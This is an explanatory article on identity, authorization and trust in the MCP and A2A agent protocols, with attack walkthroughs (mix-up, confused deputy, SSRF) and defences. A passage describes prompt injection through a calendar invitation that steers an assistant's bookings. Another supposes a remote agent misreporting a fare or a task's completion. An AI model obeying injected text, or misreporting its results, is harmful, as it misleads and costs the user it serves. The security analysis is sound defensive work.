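# Trust and authentication in the agent protocols MCP and A2A

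## What MCP and A2A connect, and what trust means between the parties

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) are open standards for connecting AI systems to other software. MCP connects an application built around a language model to tools and data, such as a calendar, a database or a company's files. A2A connects AI agents to each other, so that one agent can hand a task to another, follow its progress and collect the result. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps towards a goal.

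MCP and A2A let programs work together even when their makers have never dealt with each other. A request can make a purchase, delete a file, or send a private document to the wrong place. Each program therefore needs a way to determine who the other party is, what that party may do, and how far to rely on what it sends back. The protocols specify part of this and leave the rest to the people who build and run the programs.

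### Origins and governance

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Until then, developers needed a custom integration for every combination of model and platform, according to The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins* (2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025 to remove the need for similar custom work between agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chain and financial services kept finding that agents built on different frameworks needed custom code for each pairing before they could hand work to each other. In June 2025 Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which addressed similar problems, merged into A2A that August. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, followed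 in March 2026.

The Agentic AI Foundation now governs both MCP and A2A. The Linux Foundation launched it in December 2025 with founding contributions from Anthropic and OpenAI, and MCP was among its first projects. A2A's move there became public on 17 August 2026. MCP versions are named by date, and noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) points out that the version of 28 July 2026 is the first since MCP moved to the foundation.

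The foundation governs only the text of the standards. Anyone can write an MCP server or an A2A agent and put it on the internet without the foundation's approval. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the specification that lays out the parties and their duties, gives as its first design principle that servers should be "extremely easy to build". AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 MCP servers had been published by February 2026. An application that uses MCP can therefore reach many programs written by strangers, and a program's correct use of the protocol is no evidence that it can be trusted.

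### The parties, in one example

Suppose Ana, who lives in London, wants to spend two days in Lisbon in the week of 9 November. She asks the travel assistant on her laptop to find a gap in her calendar and book the flights. The assistant reads the calendar through MCP and hands the booking to a travel company's agent through A2A.

On the MCP side, Ana is the user and the travel assistant is the host, the application that contains the language model. The host runs a separate MCP client, a component that handles a single connection, for each MCP server it uses. The MCP server here is a program that the calendar provider runs on the internet, but an MCP server can also run on Ana's own machine. The server offers tools, which are functions that the model can call. Each tool has a tool description, text that describes for the model what the tool does and when to use it. The authorization server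 prompts Ana to approve or refuse the assistant's request to read her calendar and, if she approves, issues the credential that the assistant needs to read it.

The MCP specification puts most of the responsibility on the host. The host decides which connections to allow, obtains the user's consent, enforces security policy and gathers what the servers return. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

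A2A has fewer roles than MCP. The client agent hands out a task and the remote agent accepts it. Ana's assistant, which acts as a host in MCP, is a client agent when it contacts the travel company. The remote agent publishes an agent card, a document that states its name, skills, addresses and login requirements. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* includes "opaque execution" as a guiding principle, which means that agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities and exchanged information, without needing to show each other their plans or tools. Competing companies could hardly cooperate otherwise, but the client agent has to rely on the remote agent's own description of what it can do.

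Huawei, for example, already uses A2A as the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside other companies' apps. Celia can hand these agents long-running tasks.

### One request through both protocols

Ana types her request. The host has already fetched the calendar server's list of tools, and it gives the model her request together with the tool descriptions. The model picks a tool called `list_events`, and the MCP client sends the call over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The body of the message is in JSON, a text format made up of names and values:

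```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: list_events
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "list_events",
   "arguments": {"from": "2026-11-09", "to": "2026-11-13"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
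     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "travel-assistant", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

The server checks the access token, looks up the five days and returns Ana's appointments. The host adds them to the model's input, and the model finds that she is free from Tuesday the 10th to Thursday the 12th.

Guides from before the summer of 2026 describe an older way of connecting. The client and server began with a handshake in which they agreed on a protocol version and listed their features, and the server could then issue a session ID for the client to repeat on every later request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records the removal of both the handshake and the session ID. Each request now carries its own metadata in the `_meta` block, so any copy of the server can answer it. The motive was mostly practical. A remote server can now run behind an ordinary load balancer,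 which spreads requests over several machines, with no shared store of sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that must remember something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, gives the model an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument.

The specification recommends that clients include the `clientInfo` entry in that metadata. The client fills in the name itself, and any program can write "travel-assistant" there, so the entry is useful in a log but can't be used to verify who sent the request.

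For the booking, the assistant reads the travel company's agent card, finds an address and a login method that it supports, and sends an A2A message:

```
POST /a2a HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <another access token>
A2A-Version: 1.0
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {"message": {
   "messageId": "5d0c9a7e",
   "role": "ROLE_USER",
   "parts": [{"text": "Book the cheapest return flight from London
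     to Lisbon, out 10 November, back 12 November, up to 250 pounds."}]}}}
```

(The text value is split across two lines here for legibility.) The role is "user" even though a program wrote the sentence. In A2A, that label means the message came from the client's side, and a human may never have seen it.

The MCP call names a function and supplies its arguments, whereas the A2A message states a goal in ordinary English and leaves the method to the recipient. The remote agent opens a task, a record with an identifier and a state, and by default the call stays open until the task ends or the agent needs something more from the client. Meanwhile, the travel company's agent searches fares and reserves seats, and may well use its own MCP servers to do so. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) expects agents to combine the protocols this way, accepting work through A2A and calling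 MCP servers to complete it. Ana's assistant does not see those calls. It receives the task back in the state `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` with an artifact (the protocol's term for an output), in this case a confirmation of a return flight at 240 pounds, described as the cheapest available. The assistant reports this to Ana.

### Four questions inside the word "trust"

Should Ana's assistant trust that confirmation? The word runs together four separate questions:

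- Who is speaking?
- Did anyone alter the message on the way?
- What may the speaker do?
- Is what the speaker says true?

Both protocols use three standard web techniques to deal with identity, alteration and permission. The A2A Protocol project's overview of version 1.0 lists TLS, JSON Web Signature and the authorization standard OAuth 2.0 among the specifications A2A depends on. MCP's authorization rules also build on OAuth.

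Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects connections to web addresses that begin with "https". When a connection opens, the server presents a certificate from a recognised certificate authority, which vouches that the holder of a particular cryptographic key controls a particular domain name. The server also proves that it holds that key. After that, nobody between the client and the server can read the traffic or change it undetected.

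A signer computes a digital signature from a document's contents with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the contents have not changed since. TLS protects a message only while it travels over one connection, but a signature can still be checked after the document is copied or stored, which makes it suitable for documents such as agent cards. Whoever checks the signature still needs a reliable way to learn whose key it is.

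An access token is a credential that an authorization server issues and a program attaches to its requests, as in the `Authorization` lines above. It gives the program limited permissions. For example, Ana's calendar token might allow reading but not writing, and might expire after an hour. The word "Bearer" means that anyone who holds the token can use it, including a thief.

Suppose all of this works in the booking. The certificate shows that the assistant reached the travel company's domain, TLS delivered the confirmation exactly as the company's agent sent it, and the token allowed the agent to book on Ana's account up to the limit she set. The assistant still cannot tell from these checks whether 240 pounds was the cheapest fare. The company may have had a seat at 180 pounds on which it earned less commission. Its language model may have misread the fare table, or marked the task as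 completed before the airline had accepted the reservation. The certificate, the encryption and the token would look the same in all these cases as in an honest, correct booking, because none of them verifies what the reply says.

The assistant also cannot inspect how the other agent produced its reply. As Ghumare describes the design, a client receives a card, a task identifier and the task's successive states, but does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Ana can check whether the reservation exists by typing the booking reference into the airline's website, which is a good check but is not part of A2A.

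Authentication gives Ana some reason to believe what a travel company tells her, because a company that has proved its identity has a reputation to lose, and she can complain to it, leave it or sue it. People rely on businesses on this basis every day, and it is probably enough when the company is established and the sum is modest. The reasoning is weaker when the remote agent belongs to an unknown organisation, since a certificate for a newly registered domain costs little or nothing. It also depends on someone noticing the false statement, and Ana may never learn about the seat at 180 pounds.

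### When an honest party passes on hostile text

The calendar exposes Ana to a different risk, which accountability does little to reduce. Anyone who knows her email address can send her an invitation, and many calendars display invitations before their owner accepts them. A stranger could put a sentence addressed to the assistant in the event's description, for instance to steer Ana's bookings towards a particular agency. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when a model follows text from an outside source as if it were an instruction from its user. It can succeed because the model receives Ana's request, the tool descriptions and the calendar entries together as text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from data.

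The calendar provider has done nothing wrong. Its server proved its identity, used only the permission that Ana gave it and returned the entry accurately. TLS ensured that the stranger's sentence arrived unchanged. An instruction is neither true nor false, but it belongs with the question of truth because here too the assistant goes wrong by relying on a message's content after every check on its origin has passed.

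MCP's separation of servers offers only limited protection here. It restricts what servers receive, so the calendar server can't read Ana's conversation or look into her other connections. But the calendar entry still enters the host, where the model reads it alongside everything else and can act through any connection the host has open. A sentence that came in through a permission to read a calendar can therefore influence a purchase made through A2A. The travel company's agent would receive a properly authenticated request from Ana's assistant and could not detect that a stranger had shaped it.

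## How an MCP client and server identify each other and obtain permission

When Ana's travel assistant read her calendar, it attached an access token to the request. To get the token, the assistant had to find the authorization server responsible for the calendar, identify itself there and send Ana to a web page where she could approve or refuse access. This procedure comes from OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for letting one program access a person's account with another, and MCP adds some rules to it.

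### Where the OAuth rules apply

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, which sets out the procedure, makes authorization optional, so an MCP server may answer any client without asking for a token. A server that restricts access over HTTP "should" follow the OAuth rules. In internet standards, "should" is weaker than "must" because it allows exceptions for good reason.

Local servers do not use this procedure. The host starts the server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, a transport the specification calls stdio. The server should take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means an API key the user has put in a settings file. The client identifies the server only as the program it started, and the server accepts requests from whatever process started it.

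A malicious local server hardly needs a token, because it runs with the same privileges as the client and can open Ana's files directly unless the host confines it. Model Context Protocol therefore requires clients that offer one-click setup of local servers to show the user the full command and get approval before running it.

### From a refused request to an access token

Suppose the assistant contacts the calendar server for the first time. All it has is the server's address, which Ana copied into its settings. It sends a request without a token, and the server's refusal includes directions:

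```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.calendar.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="events:read"
```

Status code 401 means that the request lacks valid credentials. The scope is the name of a permission, here for reading events. The long address leads to a JSON document about the server, the protected resource metadata. If the refusal gives no such address, the client looks in two standard places on the server's domain. The document names the server and its authorization servers:

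```
{"resource": "https://mcp.calendar.example/mcp",
 "authorization_servers": ["https://login.calendar.example"]}
```

The list must have at least one entry, and the client chooses if there are several. MCP is stricter here than the general standard, the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (2024), which makes the list optional.

Each entry is an issuer identifier, a web address that serves as the authorization server's name. The client uses it to work out where to fetch a second JSON document, the authorization server's metadata. This document gives the authorization endpoint, where the user logs in and consents, and the token endpoint, where programs collect tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to try two or three locations in a fixed order, then check that the document's `issuer` value is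 identical to the identifier used to build the address. If a document at `attacker.example` gives its issuer as `https://honest.example`, the client must reject it.

The client also needs a client ID, a name for itself that the authorization server accepts. With that in hand, it opens Ana's browser at the authorization endpoint. The address carries the details of the request (split over several lines here, and without the usual web encoding):

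```
https://login.calendar.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=events:read
  &state=<random value>
  &code_challenge=<hash of a secret>
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &resource=https://mcp.calendar.example/mcp
```

Ana logs in, sees which program is requesting access and to what, and approves. The authorization server then sends her browser to the redirect URI, the address where the client receives the response. The redirect includes an authorization code, a short-lived string that the client can exchange for a token, and the `state` value, which lets the client discard responses to requests it never made.

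The authorization code passes through the browser, where another program might see it. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) prevents anyone who steals the code from exchanging it for a token without a second secret. Before opening the browser, the client generates this random secret, called the code verifier, and sends only its hash, called the code challenge. To collect the token, the client sends the code and the verifier, and the authorization server checks that the verifier's hash matches the challenge. A thief can't compute the verifier from the hash. Under MCP's draft security rules, clients must stop if the authorization server's metadata does not list support for PKCE.

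The client must send a `resource` parameter in both the authorization request and the token request to identify the MCP server it wants the token for. The authorization server can then write that server's address into the token as its audience, and the MCP server must refuse any token not meant for it. The same rule forbids an MCP server from forwarding its client's token to another service.

The audience matters because a dishonest server can name another service's authorization server as its own. Suppose Ana adds a restaurant-booking server, `https://mcp.tables.example/mcp`, run by a dishonest operator. Its metadata falsely names `login.calendar.example` as its authorization server, and none of the steps above includes checking this with the calendar provider. Ana sees her calendar provider's genuine login page and approves, and the client sends the resulting token to the restaurant server.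 If the calendar server accepted that token, the restaurant's operator could read her calendar. With the `resource` parameter, the token names `mcp.tables.example` as its audience, so the calendar server rejects it. An authorization server may also refuse to issue a token for an address it does not know.

This protection depends on software that the client doesn't control. MCP requires clients to send the parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it. An authorization server that ignores the parameter may issue a token with no particular audience, and the calendar server then needs another way to detect that the token was not meant for it.

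If Ana later asks the assistant to add the Lisbon trip to her calendar, a read-only token isn't enough. The server replies with status 403 and the name of the missing scope, and the client sends Ana through consent again, requesting the old and new permissions together. The MCP server effectively determines what the client requests, because the client must treat the scopes in the server's reply as authoritative. If the first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope listed in the server's metadata. The specification justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client can't interpret an unfamiliar service's permissions. The decision is left to the authorization server, which may grant fewer scopes than requested, and to Ana, who may approve the request without reading the consent page.

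### What a client ID proves

The authorization server needs a client name to show on the consent page and an address to send the authorization code to. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) offers three methods for providing them and recommends that clients try them in this order: pre-registration, Client ID Metadata Documents, Dynamic Client Registration. If none works, the client asks the user to enter the details.

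Under pre-registration, the assistant's developer, or Ana herself, signs the program up with the calendar provider in advance and receives a client ID, sometimes with a secret. The provider can vet the developer during sign-up, so this can be the strongest of the methods, but its strength when the program later makes a request depends on the secret. A company can keep a secret on its own web server, but not in a desktop program distributed to the public. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP clients often run in environments where they can't reliably protect a secret. Without one, a client ID is a public string that any program can copy. Pre-registration also scales badly when thousands of servers may connect with any number of clients.

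In Dynamic Client Registration, the client sends its name and redirect URIs to a registration endpoint, and the authorization server returns a new client ID, with no person involved. The ID proves only that some program sent that request. The program could have given any name and registered a redirect URI on an attacker's website. The previous version of the rules, from Model Context Protocol (2025), listed this method as an ordinary option. The July 2026 version deprecates it but keeps it for authorization servers that don't support newer methods.

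Client ID Metadata Documents are the intended replacement. The client ID is itself a web address, and the developer publishes a description of the client there:

```
{"client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
 "client_name": "Travel Assistant",
 "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]}
```

The authorization server fetches this document and checks that the `client_id` inside matches the address exactly and that the redirect URI in the request is on the list. Only someone who controls that address can publish there, so the provider can connect the request to a domain name without having met the developer. It can then accept every domain, only domains it trusts, or only domains that pass some test of age or reputation. The proposal that added this method to MCP describes trust as based on the client's domain instead of prior registration. The developer still chooses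 the name "Travel Assistant", so the domain beside it on a consent page is better evidence of who is making the request.

The document establishes who published it, but anyone can cite its address in a request. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the draft standard behind the method, addresses this for clients that can keep a private key secret. The developer publishes the matching public key through the document, and the client signs its token requests with the private key. A valid signature shows that the sender holds the developer's key. This works for an assistant that runs on its maker's own servers, but not for a desktop program that ships with the same key for every customer, because every customer would have the key.

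Desktop programs are the weak case for another reason as well. They commonly receive the authorization code on localhost, an address by which a computer refers to itself. Programs on one machine share that address and differ only in their port number. Suppose Ana has installed a harmless-looking game that contains hostile code:

1. The game opens the calendar provider's authorization page in her browser and gives the travel assistant's metadata address as its own client ID.
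2. It listens on a localhost port and gives that as the redirect URI.
3. The provider fetches the assistant's genuine document, and Ana sees the genuine name and domain.
4. She approves, and the code arrives at the game.

The provider can't stop this by requiring one port, because Parecki and Smith exempt randomly assigned ports on the local machine from exact matching. PKCE doesn't help either, because the game started the exchange and so made the verifier. The attacker needs a program on Ana's machine and a click from Ana, and that program may already be able to read her files. But the attack also produces a token for a cloud account, and the attacker can use that token from anywhere until it expires.

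MCP's draft security rules require the authorization server to display the hostname of the redirect URI, and recommend an extra warning when the client uses only localhost. But the real travel assistant produces the same hostname and warning, so the user cannot use them to identify the false request. The rules also allow authorization servers to demand attestation, which here would be evidence of which program is running. This would help distinguish the two programs, but it is optional and harder to provide.

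A client ID issued by one authorization server is not valid at another, so clients must record which server issued each pre-registered or dynamically registered credential. If a calendar server's metadata changes to name a different authorization server, the client may not send its old credentials to the new one. Otherwise, an MCP server could collect a client's secret by editing its own metadata. Metadata-document IDs are an exception because they contain no shared secret and the same web address works with every authorization server.

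### A mix-up attack and the issuer check

An MCP client may deal with many authorization servers over its lifetime, and the operators of the MCP servers choose them. A malicious authorization server can try to make the client send it an authorization code that an honest one issued, which is known in OAuth as a mix-up attack.

Suppose the restaurant service from the earlier example runs its own authorization server, `https://login.tables.example`. The calendar provider's authorization server, `https://login.calendar.example`, is honest. Ana's assistant uses a metadata document as its client ID and follows the procedure, except that it skips the issuer check.

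1. Ana connects the restaurant server. The assistant notes that this attempt belongs to `login.tables.example` and opens her browser there, with a code challenge.
2. The hostile server shows no login page. It redirects the browser to `login.calendar.example`, copying the client ID, the redirect URI, the state and the code challenge. It replaces the scope and the resource with those of Ana's calendar.
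3. The calendar provider receives what looks like a normal request from the travel assistant. Ana approves it, or the provider skips the question because she approved the assistant last week.
4. The calendar provider sends a code to the assistant's redirect URI.
5. The assistant still has `login.tables.example` on record for this attempt, so it sends the code and the verifier to that server's token endpoint.
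6. The attacker forwards both to the calendar provider and receives a token for Ana's calendar.

Ana might notice that she set out to connect a restaurant and ended up at her calendar provider, but that would be a weak warning, since many legitimate services send their users to another company to log in. PKCE doesn't stop the attack because the assistant itself sends the verifier to the attacker. The `resource` parameter also fails, because the attacker rewrote it before it reached the honest server. And because the assistant's client ID is the same web address everywhere, the attacker doesn't have to find out which ID the calendar provider uses for it.

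RFC 9207, *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett), defines the defence. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer it expects. The authorization server then puts its own issuer identifier in a parameter named `iss` in the response that carries the code. In step 4 the response now includes `iss=https://login.calendar.example`, but the assistant has recorded `https://login.tables.example`. Because the two differ, the assistant discards the response and doesn't send the code to any server. The hostile server can't alter the parameter, because the response travels from the calendar provider through Ana's browser to the assistant.

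Some authorization servers do not send `iss` yet. Those that do must announce it in their metadata with a flag, `authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported`. The Model Context Protocol rules for the client cover the four combinations:

| Flag in the metadata | `iss` in the response | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| `true` | absent | Rejects the response |
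| `false` or missing | present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| `false` or missing | absent | Proceeds |

The client must compare the two addresses character by character, so addresses that differ only in capital letters or a final slash do not match. The rules also apply to error responses. If the addresses do not match, the client must not display the error text, because an attacker might have written it.

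According to the specification, the third row accommodates authorization servers that begin to send `iss` before they update their metadata. The row also matters for security, because the client reads the flag from the metadata of the server it selected, and in a mix-up attack that server is the attacker's. If a missing flag allowed the client to ignore `iss`, the attacker could disable the defence by leaving the flag out.

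The fourth row leaves a gap if the calendar provider never sends `iss`. The hostile server can then leave out the flag, and the client proceeds into the attack. The client can't fix this alone. MCP currently only recommends that authorization servers send the parameter, with a requirement expected in a later version. Some commercial login services already send it. For example, LoginRadius' *Authorization Response Issuer Identifier (RFC 9207)* documents the parameter as part of all the company's login flows.

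The check also depends on the assistant having recorded the correct issuer. Suppose the assistant copies the `issuer` field from the hostile server's metadata without validating it. The attacker publishes a document at `login.tables.example` that gives the issuer as `https://login.calendar.example` but keeps the token endpoint at `login.tables.example`. The assistant records the calendar provider as the expected issuer. The attacker then redirects the browser to the real calendar provider, as before, and the response arrives with `iss=https://login.calendar.example`. This matches the recorded value, so the assistant sends the code to the attacker's token endpoint. The earlier discovery rule prevents this by forbidding the client from using a document fetched from an address built on `login.tables.example` unless the document names `login.tables.example` as its issuer.

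### What the client knows about the server

After a successful exchange, the calendar server can use the token to establish which user approved access, and for which client ID, scopes and audience. The token comes from an authorization server that the calendar server has reason to trust, because the calendar provider chose it. The evidence about the client still has the weaknesses described above.

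The client gets nothing comparable about the server. It can check only that it connected to the address in its settings and that the certificate matches the domain. Everything else comes from the server itself, including which authorization server to use. A criminal who registers a domain that resembles the calendar provider's can obtain a valid certificate for it, run an authorization server and complete every step above without violating the protocol. Whether Ana has the right address depends on where she found it, perhaps in a registry or a colleague's message.

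A server can also state its name and version in a field called `serverInfo`. Like the client's `clientInfo`, this is an unverified self-description. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" that advertised production database settings and what looked like many API keys. Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot (a decoy meant to attract intruders) or a fabricated test.

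The July 2026 version of MCP does not change this imbalance, because none of its changes to authorization gives the client new evidence about who runs the MCP server. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and argues that together they make trust relationships more explicit and verifiable, which is fair for the relationships they cover. The refinements clarify how a client finds the right authorization server and settle some details of refresh tokens and added permissions. They also require the client to check `iss`, to use credentials only with the server that issued them, and to declare whether it is a web or a desktop program when it registers dynamically.

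### When the server supplies hostile addresses

During discovery, the client fetches addresses supplied by a server it doesn't know yet. A hostile server can put an address of its choice in the `resource_metadata` field of the 401 reply, in the list of authorization servers, or, if it controls one of those servers, among the endpoints in that server's metadata. This happens before any user has consented to anything and before any token exists.

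The danger is greatest when the client runs on a company's servers instead of on a laptop. It may then be behind the company's firewall and able to reach administration pages, databases and other services that block outside traffic. If the hostile server gives an internal address as the location of its metadata, the client sends a request to that address, an attack called server-side request forgery. The attacker may learn from error messages which internal machines exist, or receive part of a reply. Giving an internal address for the token endpoint is worse, because the client posts data there, which can change something on the service that receives it.

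Cloud platforms are a particularly valuable target because many of them run an internal metadata service that gives programs temporary credentials for a company's cloud account. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a study by the cloud-security company Wiz, obtained credentials from such services through a small number of MCP servers. The researchers called tools that fetched web addresses, so the requests came from the servers and not from a client doing discovery, but the result shows that one misdirected request can yield cloud credentials.

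The Model Context Protocol requires clients that run on servers to consider the risk that a discovery URL will lead them to an internal address, but it only recommends particular defences. Clients should require HTTPS, block private and reserved address ranges, and apply the same checks to every redirect, because a public address can redirect the client to an internal one. Checking the domain name once is not enough, because an attacker who controls the domain can point it to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later. The specification suggests sending discovery traffic through a proxy that blocks internal destinations when the connection opens.

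On a laptop, the address of the login page is itself a risk because the client opens it in a browser. If it contains script instead of a web address, a client that doesn't check it can run that script inside its own window. If the client opens the browser through the operating system's command line, part of the address may run as a command. The specification requires clients to accept only web addresses and forbids them from using a command shell to open them.

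Client metadata documents expose the authorization server to the same risk. A server that supports them fetches an address supplied by an unknown client, and a hostile client can supply an internal address. Parecki and Smith forbid the server to follow redirects automatically during this fetch.

### How many deployed servers ask for credentials

Zhou and colleagues published the most informative count of authentication methods on MCP servers in May 2026. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidate endpoints. They sent each one an MCP handshake and kept the 7,973 that answered properly. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or API key. Two researchers checked 100 servers and found one that was not an MCP server, so the sample seems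 to contain few false positives.

The figure of about 40% covers only servers that the two search engines could find, which may exclude those behind company firewalls or large content-delivery networks. The figure alone is also weak evidence of harm. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was an internal customer database, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and phone numbers.

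Wiz reports that about 70% of the exposed servers it found gave their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, and about 42% returned real data when it called a tool. The gap between these figures matters because a server can publish its list of tools and still refuse to run them. Wiz sells cloud security and does not state how many servers it examined, though it notes that some operators allow anonymous access on purpose. Goldberg's earlier and smaller scan, reported in *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 servers through Shodan. His team checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without authentication, though this doesn't establish that a stranger could use the tools.

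A Censys probe counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026. It read what the services advertised but didn't call any tools. Of these services, 11,379 listed at least one tool, and roughly 90 had tools with names such as `run_command`. Censys doesn't report what share of services require authentication, and that share can't be calculated from its count, because the count may omit services that demand a token before answering anything.

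Servers that do use OAuth often implement it badly, judging by a second part of Zhou and colleagues' work. They tested 119 servers (not the same 119 as Goldberg's) and confirmed at least one flaw in every one:

- 114 let an anonymous caller register a client with any redirect URI.
- 81 accepted requests without PKCE, or with a weak form of it.
- 72 did not show the user the redirect URI on the consent page.
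- 28 did not properly check the redirect URI against the registered one.

These proportions don't apply to MCP servers in general. The researchers could automate their tests only on servers that supported Dynamic Client Registration, and they excluded servers that they couldn't reach or that admitted only a company's own staff. That selection almost guarantees a high count for the first flaw, since open registration exists to accept clients, and therefore redirect URIs, that the server has never seen. The missing PKCE checks are more informative, because a server with open registration can still require PKCE. An attacker can also combine the flaws. On one server, the researchers found that a victim who followed a crafted link and approved the request would have sent the code to the attacker's site, where the attacker could have exchanged it without a verifier.

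The missing logins may be partly due to how recent the rules are. MCP had no authorization procedure at its release in November 2024. It added OAuth in March 2025, the audience check in June and metadata documents in November of that year. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still negotiate the original 2024 version, and it connects the missing logins to that. Censys, however, found 89.4% of its services on the March 2025 version. Both figures may largely reflect which version the scanner proposed, because in the old handshake a server answered with the client's proposed version if it supported it. All of these surveys also appear to rely on that handshake, which MCP removed in July 2026, so they could miss servers that support only the new version.

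## How a user's authority is passed on through servers and agents

When Ana's assistant read her calendar, it dealt directly with the server that the token was for. To book her flight, Ana authorizes the assistant, the assistant gives the task to the travel company's agent, and that agent may call an airline's MCP server to issue the ticket. The airline has never dealt with Ana's assistant, but it has to decide whether the request comes on behalf of Ana, the travel company, or someone who has tricked one of the programs in between. In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, Trent (2026) asks "whose token is it?" about the last system in such a chain.

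A program in the middle can use its own credential, but then the next service may receive no information about Ana. It can forward the token it received, but that token was not issued for the next service. Or it can ask an authorization server for a new token that identifies both Ana and the program.

### The confused deputy in an MCP proxy server

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using that authority for them. Model Context Protocol describes how this can happen with an MCP proxy server, which gives MCP clients access to another company's service. Suppose a firm called FileBridge runs such a proxy, and Ana uses it to let her assistant read her files at a storage company.

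This takes two tokens, one for the assistant to use with FileBridge and one for FileBridge to use with the storage company. FileBridge registered with the storage company once and uses the same client ID there for every user and AI application, so the storage company's consent page names FileBridge, whichever application started the request. FileBridge may have no alternative to sharing one ID, because many services don't let clients register automatically.

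The attack goes as follows:

1. Ana connects her assistant to FileBridge. FileBridge sends her browser to the storage company, where she logs in and approves FileBridge.
2. The storage company leaves a cookie in her browser that records her consent to FileBridge's client ID.
3. An attacker registers a new client with FileBridge through Dynamic Client Registration and gives an address on the attacker's own website as the redirect URI.
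4. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts an authorization request at FileBridge for the new client. She clicks it.
5. FileBridge sends her browser on to the storage company with its usual client ID. The storage company finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The storage company confirms Ana's consent to FileBridge. FileBridge then issues its own authorization code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's website.
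7. The attacker exchanges this code for a FileBridge token and reads Ana's files through FileBridge.

The attacker never obtains the storage company's token but doesn't need it, because FileBridge uses that token for anyone who presents a valid FileBridge token. PKCE doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker started the request and so knows the code verifier. The storage company behaved reasonably, since Ana had approved FileBridge. FileBridge wrongly treated her consent to FileBridge as consent to every client of FileBridge.

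According to Model Context Protocol, the attack needs all four of these conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the other company's authorization server.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically.
- The other company's authorization server sets a consent cookie after the first approval.
- The proxy forwards the user without first getting her consent to the particular MCP client.

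Per-client consent removes only the last of the four conditions, which is practical because FileBridge controls its own consent page but not the storage company's cookies or registration rules. FileBridge has to keep a list of the client IDs each user has approved and check it before step 5. The attacker's client isn't on Ana's list, so FileBridge shows her a page that names the client, the storage permissions it requests and the redirect URI.

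Dropping Dynamic Client Registration would be a less reliable fix. An attacker could publish a client metadata document on their own domain and use the document's URL as the client ID. A proxy that accepted any domain and did not ask for per-client consent would still be vulnerable.

FileBridge also has to prevent attackers from bypassing the consent page. When the browser returns from the storage company, FileBridge compares the `state` value in the response with a value it stored earlier, for example in a cookie. It must not store that value until Ana has approved the client. If it stored the value as soon as the page appeared, an attacker could craft a request that took her browser past the page, and the comparison would still succeed. FileBridge must also stop other websites from embedding the page in a frame, where they could trick Ana into clicking "approve" without seeing what she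 was approving.

Even then, the defence depends on Ana reading the page. The attacker can register the client as "Travel Assistant", so the redirect URI may be the only visible sign of fraud. Most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested for OAuth flaws did not display the URI.

### Why an MCP server may not forward its client's token

A simpler version of FileBridge would skip the second token. The assistant would get a token for the storage company and pass it to FileBridge, which would forward it unchanged to the company. The Model Context Protocol calls this token passthrough and forbids it.

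Forwarding the assistant's token saves a login, and FileBridge doesn't have to store any tokens. But the storage company, which issued the token to the assistant, can't tell whether the assistant asked for a particular file or FileBridge decided to fetch it. Its logs may attribute FileBridge's request to the assistant, which makes an incident harder to investigate. The storage company may also assume that FileBridge checked the token, although FileBridge might be unable to read a token that another company's authorization server issued.

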